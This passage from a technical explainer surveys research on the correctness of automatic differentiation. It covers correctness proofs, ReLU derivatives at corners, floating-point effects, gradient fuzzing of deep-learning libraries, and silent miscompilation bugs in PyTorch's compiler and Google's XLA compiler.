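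For a straight-line program, which has no branches, loops or function calls, the proof takes a few lines. The claim is that after each line, every variable holds a pair (*v*, *v̇*) in which *v̇* really is the derivative of *v* with respect to the chosen input. This is true of the inputs at the start. Suppose it is true so far and the next line is *w* = *g*(*u*, *v*). The rule for *g* computes

*ẇ* = (∂*g*/∂*u*) *u̇* + (∂*g*/∂*v*) *v̇*

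which is the derivative of *w* by the chain rule. So the claim also holds after this line, and by induction it holds at the end.

Reverse mode needs a different claim. The one that De Vilhena and Pottier (2021) use in *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-By-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* treats the lines that the backward pass has already processed as a program of their own. For every variable *v* not yet processed, *v̄* is the derivative of that program's result with respect to *v*. Processing one more line, *w* = *g*(*u*, *v*), adds *w̄* ∂*g*/∂*u* to *ū* and *w̄* ∂*g*/∂*v* to *v̄*, and the chain rule again shows that the claim still holds. In the line *w* = *u* × *u*, both additions go to *ū*, which correctly receives 2*uw̄* in total.

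Both proofs assume that the derivative rule for each basic operation is right. They also assume exact real numbers.

### Functions that take functions

Programmers rarely write networks as straight-line code. The example network in *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) uses a function called `layer`, which takes the code for one neuron and applies it many times with different weights. The induction does not extend directly to `layer`, because ordinary calculus differentiates functions of lists of numbers, and the input of `layer` is itself a function. Encoding every function as a list of, say, 1,000 numbers would not help, because any continuous encoding of that length would give the same code to two different polynomials with 1,001 coefficients.

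Huot, Staton and Vákár get around this with a logical relation, which defines separately for each type what it means for a piece of code to match its transformed version:

- A changing number matches a pair if the pair holds its value and its derivative.
- A function matches its transformed version if the two turn matching inputs into matching outputs.

Induction over the program's text then shows that every piece of code matches its transformed version. For a program that takes numbers and returns a number, this match is the correctness theorem.

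A function from Lucatelli Nunes (2026), in *Freely generated categorical structures and automatic differentiation*, shows why this works. The function `applyTwice` takes a function *f* and returns the function that computes *f*(*f*(*x*)). Suppose *F* matches *f*, so that *F*(*v*, *v̇*) = (*f*(*v*), *f*′(*v*)*v̇*). Applying *F* twice gives

*F*(*F*(*v*, *v̇*)) = (*f*(*f*(*v*)), *f*′(*f*(*v*)) *f*′(*v*) *v̇*)

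and the second entry is what the chain rule requires. The proof never needs a derivative of `applyTwice`, only the fact that it preserves matching.

This proof covers forward mode, and a follow-up, *Higher Order Automatic Differentiation of Higher Order Functions* (2021), extends the method to second and higher derivatives. Brunel, Mazza and Pagani proved a reverse-mode transformation correct for a similar language. In their version each number comes with a backpropagator, a function that takes the number's *v̄* and works out what it contributes to the inputs. Backpropagators need no mutable state, but a careless implementation calls them far too often. In the program with 30 doublings, it would call the one for *x* over a billion times. The cure is a rule that merges calls,

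*k*(*z*₁) + *k*(*z*₂) = *k*(*z*₁ + *z*₂)

which is valid because backpropagators are linear. De Vilhena and Pottier note that Brunel, Mazza and Pagani had to build this rule into the meaning of their language, and that Smeding and Vákár later showed how to get the same efficiency in a standard one.

### Loops, recursion and alternatives

If a loop ends on a given input, its run on that input is a straight-line program. If the loop runs for three iterations, a trace lists the operations of all three, and reverse mode can process that list. But a slightly different input might take four iterations, and the function may have no derivative at the boundary between inputs that take three and inputs that take four. On some inputs the loop may never end.

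Abadi and Plotkin (2019), in *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language*, dealt with these problems in a small language with branches, recursion and a built-in command for reverse-mode differentiation. They defined the meaning of its programs in two ways and proved that the two always agree. One definition describes how a program runs and uses popular implementation techniques, including traces, while the other uses only real analysis. The language has no functions that take functions as inputs. *Categorical semantics of a simple differential programming language* (2021) later gave the language a more abstract mathematical model.

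Combinatory Homomorphic Automatic Differentiation, or CHAD, is a newer family of methods that transforms source code before it runs. The transformed program returns the original result and a backward function. For *f* at (2, 3), it returns 6.909 and the function that turns a number *z* into (2.584*z*, 2*z*), which gives the gradient when *z* is 1. When one program's output is another's input, CHAD runs the two in the usual order and composes their backward functions in the opposite order. It has a similar rule for every other construct of the language, so the derivatives of the basic operations determine the whole transformation. The proof is therefore short. Transforming a program and then interpreting it gives the right derivative for each basic operation, and both this procedure and differentiation itself respect all the ways of combining programs, so they agree on every program.

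CHAD originally covered only programs that always finish. In *Unraveling the Iterative CHAD*, Lucatelli Nunes, Plotkin and Vákár (2025) added while-loops and proved that the transformed program finishes if and only if the original does, and that it then returns the right derivative. If a loop runs for three rounds, the backward functions of those rounds run in reverse order, from the third to the first.

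A different difficulty arises when a program can return either one number or a pair, because its backward function needs one number in the first case and two in the second. Earlier proofs therefore translated programs into a language with dependent types, like those that record matrix sizes in Idris. Lucatelli Nunes, Simm and Vákár showed in *Simply Typed Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation with Variants* (2026) that ordinary types are enough. For this program, their backward function always takes three numbers, and a filter sets to zero those that belong to the alternative the program did not return.

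Some programmers want a backward pass that does not compute the derivative, for example when training networks with rounded weights. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so no training signal would pass through it. A common trick, the straight-through estimator, uses a slope of 1 instead. In *Programming Backpropagation with Reverse Handlers for Arrows*, Sanada, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) present a language that lets the programmer choose the backward rule for each layer. They prove that programs run as their mathematical definition prescribes. This guarantee has to be weaker than the correctness theorem because it also covers programs that replace a derivative on purpose.

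### A nested derivative that comes out as 2

Sometimes a program differentiates a function that contains a derivative of its own, for example to compute second derivatives. Consider

d/d*x* [ *x* · d/d*y* (*x* + *y*) ]  at *x* = 1, *y* = 1

When *y* rises a little, *x* + *y* rises by the same amount, so the inner derivative is 1. The outer derivative is then that of *x* · 1, which is also 1.

A naive forward-mode library returns 2. The outer call sets *x* to (1, 1), the inner call sets *y* to (1, 1), and the sum is

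*x* + *y* = (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2)

The inner call reads the second entry and returns a derivative of 2. But half of that comes from *x*, which the inner call should have held fixed. The outer call then computes (1, 1) × (2, 0) = (2, 2) and also returns 2. The error occurs because the two calls store different derivatives in the same place, even though the rules for addition and multiplication are correct.

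Siskind and Pearlmutter described this bug, called perturbation confusion, in 2005. The usual repair gives every call its own label. With *x* = 1 + *ε*₁ and *y* = 1 + *ε*₂, the sum is 2 + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂, and the inner call reads only the coefficient of *ε*₂, which is 1. *DiffSharp* (2016) describes a library for Microsoft's .NET languages that attaches such labels while the program runs. In Haskell, the type checker can keep the calls separate, according to *Demystifying Differentiable Programming* (2018). The compiler in *Efficient and Sound Differentiable Programming in a Functional Array-Processing Language* (2022) uses different variable names for the inner and outer derivatives. *Confusion of Tagged Perturbations in Forward Automatic Differentiation of Higher-Order Functions* (2012) covers cases in which labels still get mixed up.

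A theorem about programs that contain no derivatives cannot rule out this bug. Abadi and Plotkin's theorem is stronger in this respect because their language includes differentiation as a command, which a program can use inside another derivative.

### A verified library

Proofs about an idealised language do not show whether a particular implementation follows the rules. De Vilhena and Pottier closed most of this gap for one very small reverse-mode library written in OCaml.

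The library relies on effect handlers, which let an operation pause a program, pass control to other code and resume later. Each addition or multiplication in the user's program pauses it. The library computes the result, resumes the program and, once everything after that point has finished, updates the derivatives. The last operation finishes first, so the updates happen in reverse order without an explicit list of steps. Wang and Rompf, whose code inspired the design, had suggested that theirs was concise enough to serve as a specification of reverse mode. De Vilhena and Pottier objected that it is far from obvious why such code works, and wrote a separate specification:

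If *e* represents the expression *E*, then `diff e` represents its derivative *E*′, or never returns.

They proved this in the proof assistant Coq, using separation logic, a logic for programs that change memory. The proof also shows that users of `diff` cannot observe its internal changes to memory. It follows immediately that `diff (diff e)` represents the second derivative, which would be very hard to prove by tracing how the two nested calls pause and resume each other. The user's program may also contain loops and mutable variables. One example computes *x*ᵏ by repeated squaring in a loop, and the specification guarantees that its derivative is *kx*ᵏ⁻¹.

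The library accepts only expressions built from one variable, 0, 1, addition and multiplication, so it cannot differentiate *xy* + sin *x*. De Vilhena and Pottier see no obstacle in principle to adding more variables and operations. A more awkward limitation is that the proof does not apply directly to the OCaml code. OCaml has no definition precise enough for such a proof, so they translated the library by hand into a small language defined in Coq, and no proof covers the translation.

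The theorem also assumes that numbers obey the usual laws of arithmetic, but floating-point numbers do not always obey them. In the paper's example, the library differentiates (*x* + 1)³ at 4 in floating point and returns exactly 75, the correct derivative. That calculation involves no rounding because it uses small whole numbers, but calculations with most weights do involve rounding.

Frameworks used for training are much further from a proof. As far as Smeding and colleagues knew in July 2025, every published reverse-mode algorithm had either a correctness proof or good speed, but never both. Their own algorithm processes whole arrays at once to gain speed. They expect a proof to be a straightforward extension of earlier ones, but they had to give up support for most functions that take functions. (The projects Certigrad and TorchLean apply machine-checked proof to larger parts of training.)

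### Fuzzing the gradients

Frameworks have a separate derivative rule for each of many operations, and the theorems assume that these rules are right. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, tested the rules with a tool called ∇Fuzz. It generates up to 1,000 inputs for each function in a library and runs the function without differentiation, in forward mode, in reverse mode and with finite differences. The outputs should all agree, and so should the gradients. If they do, the tool repeats the test on the gradient function to check second derivatives.

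The team applied it to PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow, a smaller framework.

| Library | Bugs found | Confirmed by developers | Confirmed, in differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 80 | 77 | 64 |
| TensorFlow | 29 | 23 | 18 |
| JAX | 34 | 23 | 20 |
| OneFlow | 30 | 21 | 5 |
| Total | 173 | 144 | 107 |

Of the 144 confirmed bugs, 117 were new to the developers and 107 were in differentiation. Earlier fuzzers could find none of those 107. During the two months in which the team reported its results, PyTorch and JAX developers marked twelve differentiation bugs as high priority, and the team had reported seven of them.

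Some of the wrong rules were for very simple functions. PyTorch's `trace`, for example, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A matrix with four rows and two columns has two diagonal entries, so the gradient should contain two ones, but reverse mode returned three ones. Forward mode gave the right answer, and the disagreement exposed the bug.

Comparing the two modes is not always enough, because 47 of the 107 bugs affected both. PyTorch's `hardshrink` replaces inputs within a chosen threshold of zero with zero. With a threshold of 0, it returns every input unchanged, so the correct gradient is 1 everywhere. Both modes gave a gradient of 0 at an input of 0, and only finite differences revealed the error.

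In JAX, the first derivatives of *a*ᵇ at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 passed the test, but the second derivatives failed. Differentiating by *a* and *b* must give 0.5 in either order, but JAX returned 2 for one order and 0.5 for the other. Its developers labelled the bug urgent and fixed it immediately. Another JAX function, which picks an entry from an array, returned 1 when called normally and 4 when its gradient was also computed.

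About 19% of the tool's reports were false alarms. Without filters, two-thirds of the gradient reports would have been false, many of them at points where the function has no derivative. Rounding caused other false alarms. For example, JAX's developers rejected a report that the two modes gave 0.34375 and 0.375 for the same gradient, because the calculation used a 16-bit format that trades accuracy for speed.

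The tests ran only 26% of the lines in PyTorch's C++ code, so they provide little evidence about the rest. They also called each function on its own, while in a real network the backward pass depends on values that earlier operations stored. Ge, Mu and colleagues test whole models instead in *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026). Their tool, FlowMuT, repeatedly alters a working model and tracks the tensors passed between its operations, including their values, their layout in memory and whether they share storage. In one example, an attention computation gave the right result when its tensors had separate copies of their data but exposed a framework bug when they shared storage, though a diagram of the model's operations would be the same in both cases.

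Ge's team used FlowMuT to test the PyTorch and MindSpore frameworks, starting from 14 models. FlowMuT detected 79 bugs, compared with 28 for the best earlier tool. The team sent developers 55 reports of cases that only FlowMuT had caught, and developers confirmed 41. These counts include all kinds of framework bugs, not just wrong gradients.

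## What happens where a function has no derivative?

The correctness theorems for automatic differentiation cover programs built from smooth operations. The digit classifier is not such a program, because its hidden units replace negative totals with zero. Programmers call this operation ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative *x* and 1 for positive *x*. At *x* = 0 the graph has a corner and no derivative exists, but a library still has to return a number. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all return 0.

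### One function, several answers

The expression ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x* for every *x*, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, including at 0. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each term and computes

ReLU′(*x*) + ReLU′(−*x*)

At *x* = 2 this gives 1 + 0 = 1, which is right. At *x* = 0 it gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is wrong, and the library gives no warning.

A different convention would not solve the problem. Suppose the library returned *c* for the slope of ReLU at 0. ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) equals *x*, so its derivative at 0 is 1, and the library would compute this correctly only if 2*c* = 1. ReLU(ReLU(*x*)) − ReLU(−*x*) also equals *x*, but the library would compute its derivative correctly only if *c*² + *c* = 1. No number satisfies both equations.

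The answer depends on how the programmer wrote the function. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, wrote ReLU in three ways in TensorFlow: as ReLU(*x*), as ReLU(−*x*) + *x*, and as the average of the two. The derivatives at 0 came out as 0, 1 and 1/2. Subtracting the first version from the second gives a program that always returns 0:

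zero(*x*) = ReLU(−*x*) + *x* − ReLU(*x*)

The function zero(*x*) returns 0 for every *x*, but its computed derivative at 0 is 1. Adding a multiple of zero(*x* − *s*) to a program can therefore give the program any computed derivative at a chosen point *s* without changing its output.

### Right for almost every input

People often defend automatic differentiation by saying that corners cause no trouble because they have measure zero. A set has measure zero if a point drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing in it. A single number on a line has measure zero, and so does a line in a plane.

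*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this argument has gaps. Let *f*(*x*) = 1/2 for every *x*, and let *g*(*y*) = ReLU(*y* − 1/2) + 1/2. The function *g* lacks a derivative only at *y* = 1/2, but *f* maps every *x* to that point, so applying the chain rule to *g*(*f*(*x*)) always requires the missing derivative. The paper also constructed two continuous functions that each have a derivative almost everywhere, but whose composition has none on a set that makes up half of the interval from 0 to 1.

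The team's solution was to consider a narrower class of functions. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, a sine or an exponential, equals its own Taylor series near every point. A function is piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP, if its inputs can be split into pieces whose boundaries come from analytic functions, with an analytic formula for each piece. Differentiating each formula and using the result on the same piece gives an intensional derivative. For ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), the program's own pieces are:

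| Piece | Formula | Derivative of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| *x* > 0 | *x* − 0 | 1 |
| *x* = 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| *x* < 0 | 0 − (−*x*) | 1 |

A function can have many intensional derivatives, because there are many ways to split it into pieces. For ReLU, we can use the formula *cx* on the piece *x* = 0, for any number *c*, which makes the slope there *c*. The theory therefore allows any convention for ReLU's derivative at 0.

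Lee and colleagues proved that if a library's rule for each basic operation is an intensional derivative, then automatic differentiation computes an intensional derivative of the whole program. For any given input, each operation uses one formula, and the ordinary chain rule holds for those formulas. The result can differ from the true derivative only on thin pieces such as *x* = 0 and on the boundaries between pieces. These sets have measure zero because some non-constant analytic function equals zero on each of them, so the output is right for almost every input.

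Libraries do not always meet the condition on basic rules. TensorFlow and PyTorch return infinity for the slope of a square root at 0. The program sqrt(*x* × 0) returns 0 for every *x*, so its derivative is 0, but the libraries compute 0 × ∞ and return NaN (not a number) at every input. A rule that returned 0 for the slope at 0 would be an intensional derivative and would give the right answer.

Branches cause errors too. Mazza and Pagani (2020), in *Automatic Differentiation in PCF*, give this example:

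```
if x = 0 then 0 else x
```

A program that returns 0 when *x* = 0 and returns *x* otherwise always computes *x*, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But automatic differentiation follows the branch that the program takes, so at *x* = 0 it differentiates the constant 0 and gets 0. Mazza and Pagani studied a language with branches, recursion and functions that take functions. They call an input stable if the program runs through the same operations for all nearby inputs. Near a stable input, the program behaves like code without branches, so earlier proofs apply. They proved that the unstable inputs have measure zero.

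Automatic differentiation can give the wrong gradient at infinitely many inputs. If a program returns 0 when *xy* = 0 and *xy* otherwise, the computed gradient is wrong everywhere on the two axes except at the origin. Abadi and Plotkin avoided such errors by restricting the conditions that a branch may test, but in their language a program for ReLU never finishes when its input is 0.

### Conservative gradients

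A wrong derivative at even one point can stop training if training starts there. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a program computes *x*² but has a special case at *x* = 1, where automatic differentiation returns 0 instead of 2. Gradient descent that starts at 1 stays there, although the minimum is at 0. Bolte and Pauwels call such a point an artificial critical point.

To study training, they needed a property that relates gradients to changes in the loss. They introduced one in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (2019). Along any path, the slopes should add up to the total change in the function:

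*f*(end) − *f*(start) = ∫ *v*(*t*) · *γ̇*(*t*) d*t*

Here *γ̇*(*t*) is the velocity along the path and *v*(*t*) is the gradient at the current point. A conservative gradient may contain several vectors at one point, and the equation must hold for every path and every choice of vector. ReLU with any slope at 0 satisfies this condition because a path either crosses 0 in an instant, which adds nothing to the integral, or stays there with zero velocity.

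This condition is stricter than being right almost everywhere. For example, ReLU(*x*) can be treated as a function of two inputs, *x* and *y*, with no derivative on the line *x* = 0. A gradient of (*c*, 0) on that line is harmless. A gradient of (0, 1) there would also be wrong only on the line, but it would imply that the function rises along the line, when it is constant.

Bolte and Pauwels proved that automatic differentiation gives a conservative gradient if its basic rules do. They then applied this result to gradient descent on random batches. If the weights stay bounded and the learning rate at step *k* shrinks faster than 1/log *k*, then with probability 1 the weights can settle only around points where zero is among the conservative gradients or their averages. These points include artificial critical points, but Bolte and Pauwels showed in their 2020 paper that training avoids the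 artificial ones for almost every starting point and almost every scaling of the learning rates. The remaining limits are critical points in the standard sense for functions with corners, where some average of the nearby gradients is zero.

The fixed learning rate of 0.001 in PyTorch's tutorial does not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem also does not cover Adam, because it applies only to the simplest update rule. A critical point can have a high loss, so convergence to one does not imply that the network reads digits well.

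### Computers have finitely many numbers

All these results assume real numbers. The 32-bit format has only about 4.3 billion values, and any finite set has measure zero, so the theorems don't rule out automatic differentiation being wrong at every number a computer can store.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, showed that such a program exists. A slightly simpler version than theirs uses the function zero from above:

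*x* + *r* · (sum of zero(*x* − *c*) over all storable numbers *c*)

The program computes *x*, so its derivative should be 1. But at any number the computer can store, exactly one term of the sum has its corner, so the computed derivative is 1 + *r*, where the programmer can choose any *r*.

Nobody would write a network with four billion such terms. For more ordinary networks, Lee and colleagues asked how many settings of the weights give the network a derivative that automatic differentiation gets wrong, and how many leave it with no derivative.

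If every unit has its own bias, as in the digit classifier, the answer to the first question is none. Suppose a hidden unit's total is exactly 0. Lowering its bias slightly leaves its output at 0, so the loss doesn't change. If the loss has a derivative with respect to that bias, the derivative must therefore be 0. Raising the bias does raise the output, so the output must have no first-order effect on the loss. The backward pass then multiplies the library's slope for ReLU at 0 by zero, so the library's choice of slope makes no difference.

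The program ReLU(*w*) − ReLU(−*w*) escapes this argument because it has no biases, and its one weight moves both units together. With biases it becomes

ReLU(*w* + *b*₁) − ReLU(−*w* + *b*₂)

With the biases added, the function has no derivative when all three weights are 0, because changing *b*₁ alone produces a corner there. The biases therefore remove the error partly because some points no longer have a correct derivative. At such points, automatic differentiation with the usual convention still returns a reasonable result, which is a limit of true gradients at nearby settings.

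For the second question, the team proved an upper bound:

share of settings without a derivative ≤ *n* / |*M*|

where *n* is the total number of corners in the activation functions and |*M*| is the number of values a weight can take. The digit classifier has 128 hidden units with one corner each, so for one picture the bound is 128 / 2³², or about 3 in 100 million. For a batch of 32 pictures it is 32 times larger, about one in a million. With 16-bit weights, the bound for a batch rises to 1 in 16. Some networks come within a factor of two of the bound, so no general proof could improve it much.

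Convolutional layers usually share each bias among many outputs, so the stronger result does not apply to them. For fully connected and convolutional layers without biases, the team proved that wrong derivatives are possible but rare. With ReLU, the same bound *n* / |*M*| applies to wrong and missing derivatives combined.

The proof that no derivatives are wrong covers the loss on one input, and the team could not easily extend it to a batch. The theorems also do not directly cover networks with max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch of an image, or with connections that bypass a ReLU. The bound counts every setting of the weights equally, even though training visits particular ones. Most importantly, the theorems assume that the computer differentiates without rounding, although the weights are rounded numbers.

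### Does the choice at zero affect training?

Because of rounding, the value chosen for the slope of ReLU at 0 can affect training. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a digit classifier with the same starting weights and the same batches. One copy used 0 for this slope and the other used 1. Their weights were identical until step 65, then diverged when the total of one hidden unit was exactly 0. A repeat of the first run matched it exactly, which rules out other sources of randomness.

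In exact arithmetic this should almost never happen. But the smallest total in each batch was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, close to the rounding error of the 32-bit format, so a nonzero total could easily round to 0. When the team repeated the experiment with 64 bits, the copies did not diverge.

The team also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, and ran the whole digit collection through the network with each set.

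| Number format | Settings where the choice changed some batch's gradient | Share of all batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% |

For this network and 60,000 pictures, the bound *n* / |*M*| would be about 1%, far below the measured 40%. Lee and colleagues see no contradiction, because their theorems assume exact arithmetic and the effect disappears when the computation uses 64 bits.

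A changed gradient need not lead to a worse model. Bertoin and colleagues initially reported that it often did. In an image network called VGG11, setting the slope at 0 to a value beyond about 0.1 in size reduced test accuracy, and 0 seemed the best choice. Adam and batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, both reduced the effect. However, the team published an erratum in 2023. According to Boustany's *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024), the erratum states that the choice of slope matters considerably less for learning than the original paper claimed.

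Boustany's own experiments concern max-pooling, where the problem arises when values tie. If four pixels in a patch are equal, libraries give the whole gradient to the first one, but giving a quarter to each is just as defensible. Ties are common in digit pictures because much of the background is uniform. Often the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. If all four pixels equal 1.4*t*, for example, the derivative with respect to *t* is 1.4 either way, although rounding can leave a difference of around 10⁻⁷.

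To see how far the choice could go before it did harm, Boustany mixed the two rules in proportions set by a number *β*:

(1 − *β*) × (all to the first) + *β* × (equal shares)

With *β* = 100, the first of four tied pixels gets −74 and each of the others gets 25. VGG11 still trained normally in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Training became unstable only with *β* above 1,000 in 16 bits and around 10,000 in 32 bits, values that no library would use. Boustany found that the sensible choices had no effect on training loss or test accuracy. These experiments used image networks of moderate size, but they suggest that the convention at a corner matters little in practice.

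### Steps and rounding

A step function returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for all others. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The function is piecewise analytic under analytic partition (PAP), so the 0 that automatic differentiation returns is correct for almost every input. But training can't use a slope of 0 to determine whether to increase or decrease a weight.

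Rounding has the same problem. Suppose a network stores a weight *w* = 0.3 but computes with round(*w*), which is 0. If the loss is (round(*w*) − 1)², it equals 1, and any *w* between 0.5 and 1.5 would reduce it to 0. But the gradient is 0, so gradient descent never changes *w*.

Programmers therefore keep the function as it is in the forward pass and use an invented slope, called a surrogate gradient, in the backward pass. With the straight-through estimator's slope of 1, the gradient here becomes 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.15 the weight moves to 0.6, which rounds to 1. For a step function, programmers can use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead:

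*s*(*x*)(1 − *s*(*x*)), where *s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

This is 0.25 at the jump and only about 0.007 at *x* = 5, so units close to switching receive most of the signal.

The theorems about corners do not cover these substitutes. round(*w*) stays at 1 as *w* moves from 0.6 to 1.4, but the straight-through estimator's slope of 1 implies a rise of 0.8. The estimator is therefore not a conservative gradient, and the convergence results do not apply to it. A test that compares gradients with finite differences would report it as a bug. To verify such code, someone has to specify the intended substitute and check the backward pass against it rather than the derivative.

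## How do compilers change what a network computes?

Even when a script and its gradients are correct, the GPU may not run the operations that the programmer wrote. For many networks, a compiler first replaces these operations with others that should give the same results faster. If a replacement is wrong, the compiled network computes a different function from the one in the script, and there may be no error message.

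### From script to kernel

By default, PyTorch runs a script one operation at a time, so it cannot combine consecutive operations. Writing `@torch.compile` above a function switches on PyTorch's compiler, which works on many operations together. In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the compiler on more than 180 models. On average, trained networks ran 2.27 times as fast and training ran 1.41 times as fast.

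Compilation starts when the program first calls the function. A component called TorchDynamo reads the function's Python instructions and records the tensor operations as a graph. The graph has no `if` statements, so TorchDynamo records only the branch that the current input takes. Suppose a function joins two lists, *x* and *y*, then doubles every entry if the result has more than two entries and adds 2 to every entry otherwise. If the first call passes two lists of three, the graph contains only the doubling. TorchDynamo stores it with a guard, a condition for using it again:

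length(*x*) + length(*y*) > 2

Later calls check the guard, and if it fails, the compiler makes a new graph. If a branch depends on the values in a tensor instead of its size, the compiler ends the graph there, lets Python run the branch and starts another graph after it.

Next comes optimization. A component called AOTAutograd adds the backward pass and rewrites in-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one. TorchInductor then fuses operations, so that one kernel does the work of several. For example, the compiler replaces log₂ *x* with ln *x* × 1.442695, which is two simpler operations. Without fusion, they would need two kernels:

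```
kernel 1:  for each i:  t[i] = log(x[i])
kernel 2:  for each i:  y[i] = t[i] * 1.442695
```

After fusion, one is enough:

```
kernel:    for each i:  y[i] = log(x[i]) * 1.442695
```

For each number, the two kernels together read from memory twice and write to it twice, while the fused kernel does each once because it keeps the logarithm in the processor. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, so fusion can save a lot of time.

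Finally, TorchInductor generates code for the fused loops, in C++ for ordinary processors or in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. To locate a fault, programmers can run only part of this process. According to PyTorch's *Reporting Issues* (2025), the option `backend="eager"` runs graph capture alone, and `backend="aot_eager"` adds AOTAutograd.

### Wrong results from PyTorch's compiler

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of silent bugs in this compiler. The team collected 2,542 closed GitHub issues that mentioned `torch.compile`. They excluded 960 that were requests or did not concern a compiler bug, 1,329 that described crashes or other symptoms, and 137 that were unconfirmed, duplicated or unexplained. This left 116 silent bugs.

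| Part of the compiler | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operators: translation into simpler ones | 21 | An operation that builds diagonal matrices puts a dimension in the wrong place if the programmer counts dimensions from the end |
| Operators: generated code | 23 | The code for a special function lacks the accurate formula for one case |
| Memory: in-place operations | 25 | Taking absolute values in one tensor fails to change another that shares its memory |
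| Memory: layout | 14 | The code reads a column of a table from the wrong place |
| Graph: capture | 18 | A setting turns additions into multiplications, but the compiled program still computes 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Graph: reuse | 5 | A model that should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 on successive calls returns 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Other | 10 | A C++ compiler option allows unsafe shortcuts in arithmetic |

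Operator bugs make up 37.9% of the total, memory bugs 33.6% and graph bugs 19.8%. The model that got stuck at 5 keeps a counter of its calls. The guards did not track the counter properly, so the last two calls reused an outdated graph.

In 2021 Shen and colleagues studied three older compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph, which receive a complete graph and do not have to capture one from Python. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey that covers this work, identifies graph transformation as the stage with the most bugs. Most of the silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler also arose after graph capture.

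Li and colleagues suggest that wrong results are a bigger problem in PyTorch's compiler, where they accounted for 57 of 138 high-priority issues (41.3%), compared with 151 of the 575 bugs (26.3%) in Shen's study. But a high-priority label selects for serious bugs, and Shen's figure covers bugs of every priority. A fairer comparison uses all 1,582 issues that Li's team identified as `torch.compile` bugs, of which only 253 (16%) were about wrong results. The figures don't show that the newer compiler is more prone to silent bugs, though its developers treat them as urgent.

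### A swap that changes two tensors

In-place operations are the study's largest subclass, with 21.6% of the bugs. They are risky when two tensors share memory, which programmers call aliasing. PyTorch routinely creates aliases, because a slice of a tensor is usually a view of the same memory rather than a copy. In 17 of the 25 in-place bugs, the compiler did not correctly track which tensors were aliases.

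Li and colleagues found a new bug of this kind with AlignGuard, a testing tool they built. It occurs in this function:

```
x = 2 * x
c = torch.cat([x, y], dim=1)     # join x and y side by side
c[:, [1, 0]] = c[:, [0, 1]]      # swap the first two columns of c
return c[:, :2] + x              # add x to those two columns
```

Suppose *x* and *y* both have (0, 1) as their first row. Joining tensors should copy them, so the swap should not change *x*. The right-hand column shows what happens if *x* and *c* share memory instead.

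| Step | Separate memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Double *x* | *x* = (0, 2) | *x* = (0, 2) |
| Join | *c* = (0, 2, 0, 1) | *c* = (0, 2, 0, 1) |
| Swap | *c* = (2, 0, 0, 1), *x* = (0, 2) | *c* = (2, 0, 0, 1), *x* = (2, 0) |
| Add | (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2) | (2, 0) + (2, 0) = (4, 0) |

The uncompiled function returned (2, 2), but the compiled one returned (4, 0). An optimization that Ansel and colleagues describe could explain the difference. When TorchInductor joins tensors, it can avoid copying them by making the kernels that compute them write directly into the combined tensor's memory. This is safe only if the program does not overwrite the combined tensor while it still needs the original tensors. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority.

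### Compiler bugs in large language models

Li and colleagues report that a bug in `torch.compile` prevented OLMo, an openly released language model, from converging during training. But the GitHub issue they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests run during training, so the title shows only that compilation changed the model's test results.

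Another compiler bug affected people using a finished model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained about poor answers. Anthropic identified three bugs in its postmortem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two were a routing error and a misconfigured server. The third was in XLA, the compiler Anthropic used for Google's AI chips (TPUs), and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Willison (2025) quotes a status notice, apparently about the same bug, that dates it from August 26 to September 5 and lists some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 as also affected.

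The XLA compiler miscompiled an operation called approximate top-k. A language model gives a score to every token that could come next, and top-k finds the *k* tokens with the highest scores, from which the software picks one. The approximate version is faster but less accurate. If it misses the highest-scoring tokens, the text gets worse even though the weights and the scores are correct.

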